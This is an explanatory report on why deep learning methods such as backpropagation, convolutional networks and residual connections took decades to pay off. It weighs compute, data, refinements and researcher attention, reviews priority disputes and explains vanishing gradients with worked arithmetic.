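# Why neural network methods took decades to pay off

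## What counts as a lag and what could cause one

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Speech recognition, machine translation, image recognition and today's language models all rest on it. Researchers published its central methods between about 1970 and 1997, including backpropagation (the standard way to train a network), the convolutional network (a design for images), long short-term memory (a design for sequences such as speech) and the main algorithms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Most of the large successes of these methods came only after 2012. People still disagree about whether the missing ingredient was computing power, data, later technical improvements, or attention and money.

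### How a network learns

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function, the non-linearity, to the sum. The neurons are arranged in layers, and those between the input and output are the hidden layers. Without the non-linearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network for handwritten digits, which takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit.

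Training starts from random weights. The network processes examples with known answers, and a formula expresses how far its outputs are from those answers as a single number, the error. The gradient lists how fast the error changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent uses it to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process thousands or millions of times.

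The hard part is computing the gradient. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network to see how the error changes would take 60 million runs for a single training step in a network with 60 million weights. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook.

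A network with two weights is enough to show the procedure. It has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with no non-linearity, to keep the sums short. The input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second weight is 0.5, so the hidden neuron has the value 1 × 2 = 2 and the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the right answer is 3 and the error is half the squared difference between the two, the error is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2.

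The gradient is calculated backwards from the output. The error changes at a rate of 1 − 3 = −2 as the output rises. The output changes at a rate of 2 as the second weight rises, because the hidden neuron has the value 2, so the gradient entry for the second weight is −2 × 2 = −4. The calculation then passes back through the second weight to reach the first. The error changes at a rate of −2 × 0.5 = −1 as the hidden value rises, and the input is 1, so the entry for the first weight is −1 × 1 = −1. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight goes from 2 to 2.1 and the second from 0.5 to 0.9. The output rises to 2.1 × 0.9 = 1.89, and the error falls from 2 to about 0.62.

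This is the chain rule of school calculus, applied repeatedly. Where one value feeds into several later ones, the procedure adds up their contributions. Windows on Theory's *Yet another backpropagation tutorial* (2020) gives an example in which *u* = 5 feeds both *v* = *u*³ and *w* = *u* + *u*, and the output is *v* × *w*. The path through *v* contributes 750 to the rate of change and the path through *w* contributes 250, for a total of 1,000. In the two-weight network, the second weight halved the signal on its way back. In a deep network, the signal is multiplied by many such weights and by the slopes of the non-linearities, which is why the starting weights and the choice of non-linearity matter.

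Several people had found backpropagation before *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it popular. It was attractive because hidden neurons came to represent useful features of the task without anyone designing those features by hand.

### Lag and payoff

A method's lag is the number of years between its first adequate publication and its large-scale payoff. Payoff can mean that the method beats its rivals on a widely used task or that it runs in a mass product, and one can happen years before the other. In speech recognition, two students of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto narrowly beat the existing technology for one component in 2009; Google had the method in its Android phones by 2012, as Hinton recalled in an oral history (Galanos and Hinton, 2024). A lag is therefore hard to interpret without both dates and the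 kind of payoff.

A method can also succeed more than once, so the length of its lag depends on which success is counted. Yann LeCun trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits in 1989, and by the mid-1990s banks were using his technology to read cheques. At one point it read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI. In 2012 a much larger convolutional network, AlexNet, won the ImageNet photo-recognition contest by about ten percentage points. The lag from 1989 is about six years if it ends with the cheque readers and 23 years if it ends with AlexNet.

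The two figures differ because the tasks differ. Reading cheques required recognizing ten digits in small, clean images, while the contest required recognizing a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. So a lag depends on both the method and the task. Whether a method counts as a failure also depends on the task. Even in the late 1990s, when most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation, companies used it to detect credit card fraud. The long lags were on large tasks such as vision and speech.

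### Four candidate causes

Too little compute is the simplest explanation. Compute means the arithmetic operations available for training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that most of the algorithmic parts had been in place for decades, but the machines were unsuited to them. An ordinary processor fetches data from memory over one narrow channel, and training a network of several layers quickly used up that channel's capacity. The graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games, happened to ease this problem because it does many simple calculations in parallel. AlexNet's makers trained it on two GPUs, hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have allowed.

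Data may have been just as scarce. A network with millions of weights can fit a few thousand examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, had earlier built a collection of 9,000 images. ImageNet had 14 million labelled images. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label them. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years. Nobody could have hired workers this way in 1986, and there was no web to collect the pictures from.

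A third possibility is that the methods lacked refinements, meaning later changes that leave the core idea in place. In their textbook, Goodfellow and colleagues single out a better formula for the error and the rectified linear unit, a non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Some networks of the 1970s already used a form of rectification. Researchers then replaced it with smooth S-shaped functions. In the early 2000s they still avoided it because of a "somewhat superstitious belief", in the textbook's words, about functions with a kink, although trying it required no new chip. Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless credit most of the improvement between 1986 and 2015 to larger datasets and networks.

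Finally, too few people may have been working on neural networks, with too little money. When Hinton arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, nearly all his colleagues told him the subject was a waste of time. The 1973 Lighthill report, a hostile review of British AI research, left the country with a single faculty job in AI, by Hinton's account, although Lighthill had some sympathy for neural networks. Persistence could matter even within one group. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton recalled that he, Rumelhart and Williams had come upon backpropagation in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and abandoned it. He went back to it in 1985 and found it worked pretty well.

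Attention is hard to treat as a separate cause because it acts mostly through the others. More researchers would probably have found refinements sooner and might have gathered more data, but it is hard to see how they could have produced the GPU, which the games market paid for. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since people leave a field when its methods give poor results. Software tools are also hard to classify. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) adds easier programming languages and automatic differentiation, which is software that works out gradients, to the usual causes. Researchers used to derive gradients by hand for each new design, and made mistakes. Such tools save researchers' time, so they fit best under attention.

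### Binding and jointly binding constraints

Most accounts name several causes. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a survey, attributes the successes of the early 2010s to a combination of data, compute and better techniques. That is probably true, but it doesn't show how many years each shortage added to the delay. Working that out requires asking what would have happened if the missing data, compute or technique had been available earlier.

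This report defines constraints counterfactually. A missing ingredient was a binding constraint if supplying it alone would have brought the payoff much earlier. Two or more ingredients were jointly binding if supplying any one of them alone would not have been enough.

Suppose a method appears in 1986 and needs only two things, fast computers and a good way to set the starting weights. The payoff comes when the later of the two arrives:

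payoff year = max(year of fast computers, year of good starting weights)

The table gives the hypothetical payoff year if fast computers arrive in 2009 and researchers learn to set the starting weights in either 2010 or 1990.

| What researchers receive in 1986 | Payoff if good starting weights arrive in 2010 | Payoff if good starting weights arrive in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2010 | 2009 |
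| Fast computers only | 2010 | 1990 |
| Good starting weights only | 2009 | 2009 |
| Both | 1986 | 1986 |

Suppose neural networks pay off only once there are both fast computers, which arrive in 2009, and good starting weights. If good starting weights arrive in 2010, having fast computers in 1986 would not bring the payoff forward, and having good starting weights in 1986 would bring it forward by only one year, so the two are jointly binding. If good starting weights arrive in 1990, having fast computers in 1986 would bring the payoff forward by 19 years, so compute is binding on its own. Compute is necessary in both histories, so knowing that the eventual success needed a great deal of it is not enough to tell which one took place. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) makes roughly this complaint when it accepts cheap computation and data as a key condition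 of modern AI but calls the cost of compute a "reductive" answer because that answer leaves out the role of research.

Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s because he lacked the chips, and that even with a big enough supercomputer he would not have had the images. On this account, neither more compute nor more data would have been enough alone. The article gives little weight to design refinements. It says AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks and was "simply far larger", with 60 million weights compared with 60,000 in a 1998 network. Yet AlexNet also used rectified linear units and dropout, a technique that leaves out random neurons during training to keep the network from fitting its examples too closely. The size comparison does not show whether AlexNet would have won without these techniques.

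The table simplifies in two ways. It treats each ingredient as either present or absent, but ingredients are matters of degree and one can partly replace another. Some refinements, for instance, help most when labelled data is short. The table also treats the date each ingredient arrived as fixed, when it could have depended on the others. Researchers with much faster machines in 1986 would have run more experiments, and might have learned before 2010 how to set the starting weights well. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that S-shaped functions replaced rectification in the 1980s perhaps because they do better in very small networks, the only kind that computers could then train. If so, slow hardware helped keep researchers from seeing the benefits of rectification. Counting such indirect effects gives compute more credit than the strict definition does, and some of the disagreement between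 those who credit hardware and those who credit ideas may be about whether to count them.

### Hinton's four reasons

In January 2015, Hinton's talk *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* included a slide headed "What was actually wrong with backpropagation in 1986?" He wrote that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions about its failure, and he listed four real reasons: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers had initialized the weights "in a stupid way", and they had used the wrong type of non-linearity.

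Two of these reasons concern scale and two concern refinements. The slide does not rank them or include funding. It also leaves open how much a computer a million times faster would have helped backpropagation in 1986 if the other three faults had remained, and whether the right starting weights and non-linearity would have succeeded on the machines of 1995 if someone had found them in 1987.

Hinton's figures also vary. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the slides of a 2012 course by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, says that computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. The slides list poor initialization but not the non-linearity, although AlexNet used rectified units that same year. Part of the difference comes from the dates, because the 2012 slides explain a failure in the 1990s. If computers doubled in speed every eighteen months, they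 became about 250 times faster in twelve years, which accounts for much of the gap between "millions" and "thousands". The rest probably comes from loose rounding in a lecture.

A participant's recollection is good evidence of what people tried, what they believed and what they had to work with. Hinton remembers that the Edinburgh machine had 64 kilobytes of memory for about 40 researchers, and there is little reason to doubt that the memory was tiny. A document from the time is even better evidence of what people believed. In 1995 Larry Jackel of Bell Labs wrongly bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks work on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of a rival method, the support vector machine, wrongly bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

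Recollections are much weaker evidence about causes. Nobody in 1986 could try a computer a million times faster, so Hinton's factors are estimates made with hindsight. He had also spent decades defending the method and had reason to prefer an explanation in which it was sound. Experts have misjudged such things before. From about 2006 to 2012, many believed that ordinary layered networks would perform well only with help from other kinds of model, which turned out to be false. A 2019 University of Waterloo lecture presents Hinton's four reasons as "lessons learned", but it repeats his judgement without adding evidence for it. Hinton himself is sometimes careful about the limits of recollection. He warned his interviewer to check a second-hand story he was about to tell about the origins of the Lighthill report.

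Knowing what caused past lags would help in estimating how much AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress. If the main limit was ideas or researchers' time, automated researchers might shorten future lags using existing chips, but if it was compute, they would mostly have to wait for more of it.

Publication dates show how long each lag was, and the theory of why deep networks failed to train explains which problems the refinements fixed. Histories of single methods show the order in which the ingredients arrived. Citation counts and testimony help show whether methods were neglected. Measurements of efficiency gains help show how much the value of a new idea depends on scale, and adoption times since 2012 help show whether lags have become shorter. Experiments that retrain old networks with modern hardware or modern techniques come closest to showing what would have happened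 if one ingredient had been available without another, because they can supply the two separately.

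## Dating the inventions: rediscovery and priority disputes

The length of a lag depends on the year chosen for the invention, and every major method has several candidates. The lag from backpropagation to AlexNet in 2012 is 42 years if backpropagation dates from 1970, but 26 if it dates from 1986. The 16 years between those dates need a separate explanation, because for most of that time hardly anyone who worked on neural networks knew the method existed.

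### Backpropagation from 1970 to 1986

Control theorists had much of the mathematics of backpropagation by the early 1960s. To steer a rocket, they needed to know how changing the controls at one moment would affect the final outcome, which they calculated by working backwards through time. Henry Kelley published a version of this method in 1960. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of long short-term memory and a persistent critic of the field's usual history, considers it only a precursor. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the early systems passed derivatives from each stage to the one before it. They did not handle links that skip stages, and they did not save computation when most of the possible connections were missing.

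Seppo Linnainmaa's master's thesis of 1970 had neither limitation. He was studying how rounding errors build up in a long chain of computer calculations, and his procedure works for any network of differentiable steps. The thesis, written in Finnish, included program code but no neural networks. In *backstory of backpropagation*, a history that draws on interviews with the inventors, Liu found practically no citations of the thesis before the 2010s. Linnainmaa published a paper in English in 1976, which Liu thinks may have mattered for automatic differentiation, but not for neural networks.

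Paul Werbos came up with backpropagation around 1971 as a doctoral student at Harvard, while trying to turn Freud's theory of psychic energy into equations. His committee first doubted that the method would work and later told him it was too simple for a Harvard thesis. He finally got his doctorate in 1974 by using it to fit a statistical model of nationalism. The thesis contained the algorithm and a real computation, but its title, *Beyond Regression*, did not mention neural networks. Laveen Kanal, a pattern recognition researcher, borrowed a copy in 1975 and left it buried under other papers. In 1978 Werbos published an article announcing the method, but the journal had no room for the appendix explaining it. According to Schmidhuber, a 1982 paper by Werbos was the first to apply the method to neural networks. A course timeline in Naskrecki's *Historical Context and Timeline* lists backpropagation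 under 1974, the year of the thesis.

Sources also disagree on the date of David Parker's work. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg gives 1982 in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, while the University of Washington's *History of Neural Networks Research* gives 1985, the year of Parker's technical report. Yann LeCun published a closely related procedure in French in 1985.

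David Rumelhart derived backpropagation indirectly in 1982. He began with a known rule for training a single layer of linear neurons, treated the hidden neurons as linear too, worked out the corrections, and then put smooth S-shaped functions back in. His 1986 paper with Hinton and Williams cited neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos, and Rumelhart said in a 1995 interview that he had not known of Werbos's work. The paper added evidence, on small problems, that hidden neurons learn useful features. Schmidhuber calls it an experimental analysis of a known method, made when computing had become about 1,000 times cheaper than in 1970. Around the same time, Terrence Sejnowski used backpropagation to train NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that learned to pronounce English text and appeared on prime-time television.

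### Mathematics, use and demonstration

People who disagree about the date of backpropagation are often talking about different events. Linnainmaa wrote down the mathematics in 1970. Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1974 or 1982, depending on how one interprets his 1974 thesis. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams demonstrated it convincingly in 1986. The lag to AlexNet in 2012 is therefore 42 years from the mathematics, 38 or 30 from the first use in a neural network, and 26 from the demonstration.

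In explaining what held neural networks back, we should count a publication only if a competent person in the field could have found it and used it. A Finnish thesis on rounding errors fails that test. It is debatable whether the 1982 paper passes, but the 1986 work does.

The earlier dates raise the question of whether anything would have changed if the method had circulated more widely in the 1970s. Marvin Minsky, who had turned Werbos away at the time, said in 1991 that the method typically needed 100,000 repetitions and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. Minsky was not impartial, but the thousandfold fall in cost supports his point. But Werbos did run his political model on the computers of the day, so wider circulation might have produced demonstrations like those of 1986 some years sooner, though it is much harder to see how it could have made AlexNet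 arrive earlier.

### Rival dates for three later methods

The basic convolutional design, in which small feature detectors scan an image and later layers shrink the result, goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1979. His network organized itself by a learning rule other than backpropagation. Alex Waibel combined convolution with backpropagation for speech in 1987. Wei Zhang and colleagues did so for two-dimensional characters in 1988, according to a post by Schmidhuber that the website OKX copied, and LeCun's digit reader followed in 1989. Counting from these dates, the lag to AlexNet in 2012 is 33, 25, 24 or 23 years, so only Fukushima's date changes it much. In 1979 he lacked backpropagation, and computing cost about 100 times what it did in 1989, by the estimate in the same post. Schmidhuber would also end the lag earlier, with DanNet, a convolutional network that his group trained on GPUs.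 It won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012, all before AlexNet's victory.

Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so that a signal can bypass the layer. In May 2015, *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) described networks with adjustable gates that control how much of the signal gets through, and reported that networks with hundreds of layers could be trained directly. In December, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presented ResNet, which has no gates and had just won that year's ImageNet contest. Schmidhuber describes ResNet as a highway network whose gates are always open. *Deep Residual Learning* called highway networks concurrent work and pointed out that their gates can close and block the bypass, and that they had not shown better accuracy at extreme depths, such as over 100 layers.

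*Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, accepts that ResNet is formally a special case of the highway network. It adds that a highway network is unlikely to become a ResNet in training, because each gate has its own adjustable weights, and that the two designs had different motives. Schmidhuber maintains in *Deep Learning* (2019), an essay on his group's work of 1990 and 1991, that highway networks perform about as well as ResNets on ImageNet. But the ImageNet comparison in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) used 50-layer networks, so it does not answer the objection about networks of more than 100 layers.

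Seven months don't matter when the lag is measured in decades, but earlier precursors do. According to akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*, Sepp Hochreiter's June 1991 thesis already proposed residual connections with a fixed weight of 1. Liu finds them in a figure in a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, an early neural network.

The dates for attention are even further apart. Attention lets a network weigh how relevant each part of its input is to the others, and the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, relies on it. Schmidhuber dates the idea to March 1991, when he published "fast weight programmers", in which one network computes rapid changes to the connections of another. He says this is equivalent, apart from normalization, to a simplified, linear form of the Transformer's self-attention. The standard Transformer adds other steps, including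 the softmax, a function that turns scores into shares adding up to one. The 1991 work therefore contains related mathematics, but not the full design that beat its rivals at translation in 2017.

| Method | Early candidate | Late candidate | Payoff | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Rumelhart and colleagues, 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | 26 to 42 |
| Convolution | Fukushima, 1979 | LeCun, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 to 33 |
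| Residual connections | Hochreiter, 1991 | He and colleagues, 2015 | ImageNet contest, 2015 | 0 to 24 |
| Self-attention | Schmidhuber, 1991 | Transformer, 2017 | Translation, 2017 | 0 to 26 |

The zeros in the table come from treating the successful version of a method as the invention. Whether that is fair depends on how much of the final design the earlier work contained, which specialists dispute for residual connections and attention. The search for precursors is also biased towards early dates, because priority historians start from methods that worked and look backwards for something similar, but don't look for precursors of methods that failed. Rosenblatt's book covers so many designs, including recurrent networks and networks that associate images with sounds, that some were likely to resemble a later success.

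### Schmidhuber's case and the 2024 Nobel Prize

Schmidhuber holds that dated publications settle who deserves credit, and that anyone who unknowingly reinvents a method should cite the original after learning of it. His *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* attacks a 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton for citing their own papers on backpropagation and omitting its inventors. He also traces deep learning back to 1965, when Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, and to 1967, when Shun-ichi Amari proposed training all the layers together by gradient descent. Amari's student tested this on a five-layer network with two trainable layers. Counting from 1965 or 1967 lengthens the lag to AlexNet to 47 or 45 years. Schmidhuber acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, since his history features his own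 team prominently.

In a 2020 Reddit post, Hinton wrote that press reports crediting him with inventing backpropagation were "completely wrong" (Synced, 2020) and that he had received too much credit. His slides for *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* say that the algorithm "was invented several times" and list Werbos, Amari (with a question mark), Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart's group, but not Linnainmaa. Rumelhart regarded all of these as independent discoveries and thought his own group was the one that realized what the method could do. Grossberg rejects that as a ground for credit. In remarks quoted by Marcus in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, he grants that Werbos marketed his work badly but says that good marketing does not confer priority.

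The argument resumed on 8 October 2024, when the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Hinton "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Scientists who laid machine learning groundwork win physics Nobel*, 2024). Marcus read the citation as crediting Hinton with backpropagation. But Bradford's announcement of a discussion about the prize, *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), links the citation to the Hopfield network, which stores patterns and recalls them from similar ones, and to Hinton's Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly firing neurons.

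Schmidhuber responded to that announcement by calling the award a Nobel Prize "for plagiarism", though he allowed that some of the copying may have been unintentional. He argued that Amari had published essentially the same network as Hopfield ten years earlier, in 1972, and that neither prizewinning network matters to modern AI. He credited Hopfield with analyzing how much the network can store and with a mathematical function showing that it settles into a stable state. He did not dispute how the committee's background paper credited backpropagation. By his account, it cites Linnainmaa for the method and Werbos's 1982 paper for its use in neural networks. Both sides largely agreed on the publication dates, so the dispute was over who deserved credit.

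### Easy to find or slow to spread

Linnainmaa, Werbos, Parker, Rumelhart and LeCun all arrived at backpropagation or something very close to it between 1970 and 1985. Five inventions in 15 years suggest that the idea was easy to find. But two came by about 1971 and three from 1982 onwards. With so few cases, the decade-long gap could be chance. It could also mean that few people were looking. Rumelhart, for example, took up neural networks only after a conference in 1979.

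In the 1960s, the researchers best placed to discover backpropagation missed it. Rosenblatt wrote of "back-propagating" errors, but he meant a rough rule of thumb. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single layer by gradient descent, then spent years failing to train two. Widrow later said they had badly wanted something like backpropagation. Their artificial neurons gave all-or-nothing outputs, in keeping with the accepted view of real neurons. A small change in a weight usually leaves such an output unchanged, so the slope is zero and the chain rule can't show how to adjust the weights. Once someone dropped the all-or-nothing assumption, a graduate student could work out the mathematics. But Minsky turned Werbos away, partly because biologists still held that assumption about real neurons.

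Rediscovery also shows that the idea failed to spread, since nobody needs to reinvent a method they have read about. Liu points out that the 1986 paper became popular enough to end the need for reinvention. The number of rediscoveries therefore depends on both how easy the idea was to discover and how long it stayed obscure, and the count alone is not enough to measure either.

Even researchers who had heard of the method were not always quick to pursue it. Hinton argued to Rumelhart that backpropagation would get stuck in poor solutions, and he preferred to work on Boltzmann machines. He later tried backpropagation but abandoned it. When he came back to it and asked his research group for volunteers, all ten students refused, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend. Sejnowski, by contrast, tried it soon after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983 and found it about ten times faster than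 the Boltzmann machine's learning rule. Both men had computers that could run it, so in these few years a lack of attention held the method back more than a lack of computing power, at least for small experiments.

### Wissner-Gross's count of six advances

Soon after 2015, the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross used invention dates to argue that data had been the limiting factor. His short Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, compares the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind six celebrated advances.

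| Advance | Algorithm, age in years | Dataset, age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 |
| Google translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 | Web and news text, 0 |
| Watson at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 | Wikipedia and other documents, 1 |
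| GoogLeNet on images, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 | ImageNet, 4 |
| DeepMind on Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 |

The algorithms behind the breakthroughs were on average 18.2 years old, while the datasets were on average 2.7 years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that such algorithms often lie unused in the literature until a large, high-quality dataset becomes available.

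The averages depend heavily on how one dates the entries. Dating convolutional networks from Fukushima raises the algorithms' average to 19.8 years. But Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm by an ancestor of the version that succeeded. If GoogLeNet's algorithm dates from AlexNet in 2012, and DeepMind's from 2013, when the company published the Q-learning variant that played the games, the average drops to 10.8. He dates the datasets by later versions, however. He uses the last update for Watson's documents, although Wikipedia had existed since 2001, and the software that made the Atari games convenient for research, although the console came out in 1977. Those two earlier dates raise the datasets' average from 2.7 years to 10.2. The 1977 date is questionable, since researchers could not easily have used the games then. Still, counting ancestors for both algorithms and datasets reduces the ratio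 of their averages from nearly seven to about two.

A bigger problem is that the sample contains only successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often a good dataset appeared and nothing followed. Four of the six cases are not deep neural networks. The two that are have an average algorithm age of 24 years and an average dataset age of 3, which fits the hypothesis, but two cases are weak evidence. The Atari entry is also an odd dataset, because the program produced its own training data by playing.

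Progress on a task may also prompt the creation of a dataset, since researchers tend to build a benchmark when they think a task is coming within reach. Nobody can report a record on a benchmark before it exists, either. For both reasons, the dataset tends to look recent when the success comes, even where data was never scarce. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's rivals had the same training images and still finished about ten percentage points behind. The images may have been necessary, but that gap must have come from the method and the computers.

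Wissner-Gross did not include hardware in his count. If a payoff has to wait for its last missing ingredient, the newest ingredient probably explains the delay, but only if the list is complete. Deep Blue ran on chips that IBM had designed for chess, and AlexNet, which came two years before GoogLeNet, relied on GPUs. For some of the six advances, the hardware might have been as new as the data.

Wissner-Gross also predicted in his essay that, with the right training data, existing algorithms and hardware might within a few years produce long creative works, complete standardized exams or even pass the Turing test. Language models did later write at length and take exams, but they used the Transformer, which is usually dated to 2017, after the essay. Schmidhuber dates the core of that algorithm to 1991, which would support Wissner-Gross's view that existing algorithms could be enough.

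## Vanishing gradients and the fixes that made deep networks trainable

Backpropagation computes the exact gradient of a network of any depth, but for a long time deep networks still failed to learn. Hinton recalled in *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* that by the 1990s the method did not seem to make good use of several hidden layers, except in convolutional networks and a related design for speech. It also worked badly in recurrent networks, which handle sequences by feeding their own state back in at every step. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's makers, said in a 2015 interview, published in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, that people in the early 2000s widely believed nobody could train a network with ten hidden layers. He said their experience supported this belief, because theyFor set the weights at random, ran backpropagation and got nothing sensible.

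### One factor per layer

The chain rule explains the failure. Take a network with one neuron per layer. Each neuron multiplies the previous neuron's output by a weight *w*, which gives a sum *s*, and then applies a non-linear function *f*. A small change at the input passes through every layer on its way to the output, and each layer multiplies it by the weight and by the slope of *f*. Over ten layers, the output changes with the input at a rate of

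f′(s₁)w₁ × f′(s₂)w₂ × … × f′(s₁₀)w₁₀

The gradient for the first layer's weight contains almost the same product.

In the 1980s *f* was usually the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is *f* × (1 − *f*), which peaks at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With every weight at 1, ten layers shrink the gradient to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, of its original size. The first layer's weights then barely change from their random starting values, and the later layers receive its nearly untrained output.

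In practice the slope is usually a little lower. Hochreiter (1991), in *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, found that his neurons' outputs stayed between about 0.2 and 0.8, and took 0.22 as the average slope over that range. Multiplying ten slopes of 0.22 gives about one four-millionth.

Larger weights don't solve the problem. A weight above 4 would make up for a slope of 0.25, but a larger weight also pushes *s* away from zero, to where the sigmoid is nearly flat. If the incoming value is 0.5, a weight of 3 gives a factor of about 0.45, and a weight of 8 gives only 0.14. Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* showed that, in general, the factor goes to zero as the weight grows without limit. Bigger training steps don't help either, because they speed up the late layers as much as the early ones.

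The product can also grow exponentially if the factors are larger than 1. When Hochreiter held part of a network fixed in his thesis experiments, the remaining weights often grew until they overflowed the computer's number format, and a smaller step size only delayed the overflow.

Real layers have many neurons, so the gradient is a sum of such products, one for each path from a neuron to the output. Adding neurons raises the expected size of the sum, but the products have different signs and partly cancel. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* writes each factor as a matrix of derivatives and attributes the difficulty to the product of these matrices.

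### Storing information against learning

A recurrent network that runs for 100 steps is equivalent to a 100-layer network whose layers all share the same weights, so recurrent networks ran into vanishing gradients first. Hochreiter wanted them to use inputs from many steps earlier. His examples included a program that composes music, a vehicle that detects a wrong turn only when it reaches a dead end, and a robot that has to remember its preparations for a task.

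He showed that a weight's influence on the output depends on a product that falls or rises exponentially. Training works only if this product is near 1, and gradient descent is slow to bring it there. He also noticed that researchers made the problem worse by setting the initial weights close to zero, which made the product tiny. They did this to avoid extreme values that training would later have to undo.

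Hochreiter later compared methods on a task in which the network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence while other symbols went by. With a delay of 4 steps, a standard gradient method succeeded in up to 78 percent of trials. With a delay of 10 steps, it never succeeded, even after five million sequences. Long short-term memory, whose memory cell keeps the factor at 1, succeeded in every trial with a delay of 100 steps.

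Hochreiter wrote his thesis in German, but Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) published a related analysis in an English-language journal, titled *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*. They wanted a recurrent network to store information for any length of time, resist noise, and learn in a reasonable time. They proved that, under their definition of reliable storage, gradient descent can't achieve all three. A network that stores a bit reliably pulls its state back after every small disturbance. This also erases the later effects of any small change, which are what the gradient measures.

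Their simplest test used one neuron that feeds its output back to itself through a weight *w*. The neuron applies tanh, which is S-shaped like the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. If *w* is greater than 1, the neuron has a stable positive state and a stable negative one, so it can store one bit. At *w* = 1.25, a small change to the stored state shrinks to about 0.62 of its size at every step, and about 0.00007 of it remains after 20 steps. At *w* = 2, the neuron resists noise much better, but a small change shrinks to about 0.17 of its size at every step, and practically nothing is left after 20.

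In experiments by Bengio and colleagues, only the first three inputs mattered, and the rest of the sequence was noise. On 20-step sequences, training mostly failed if the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. Success was very rare on longer sequences. They stressed that learning becomes less and less efficient rather than impossible, and that starting with short sequences can help.

They mainly looked for alternatives to ordinary gradient descent. Simulated annealing, which tries random moves and accepts fewer bad ones over time, performed well on all three of their small problems but took about ten times as much training. They also noted that ordinary deep networks might have the same problem, but did not pursue it there.

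### Pre-training one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got around the long product by training the layers one at a time, without labels. Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a version of Hinton's Boltzmann machine with one visible and one hidden layer. Each neuron switches on with a probability that depends on its inputs. Training sets the visible neurons to an example, computes the hidden neurons, uses them to reconstruct the example, and computes the hidden neurons again from the reconstruction. The weight between a visible and a hidden neuron then rises if the two were on together more often with the example than with the reconstruction, and falls if less often.

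Once a layer is trained, its weights stay fixed and its hidden outputs become the training data for the next layer. No error signal has to cross more than one layer. Backpropagation adjusts the whole stack only at the end, using labels. By then every layer detects useful features, so a weak gradient is enough for small corrections.

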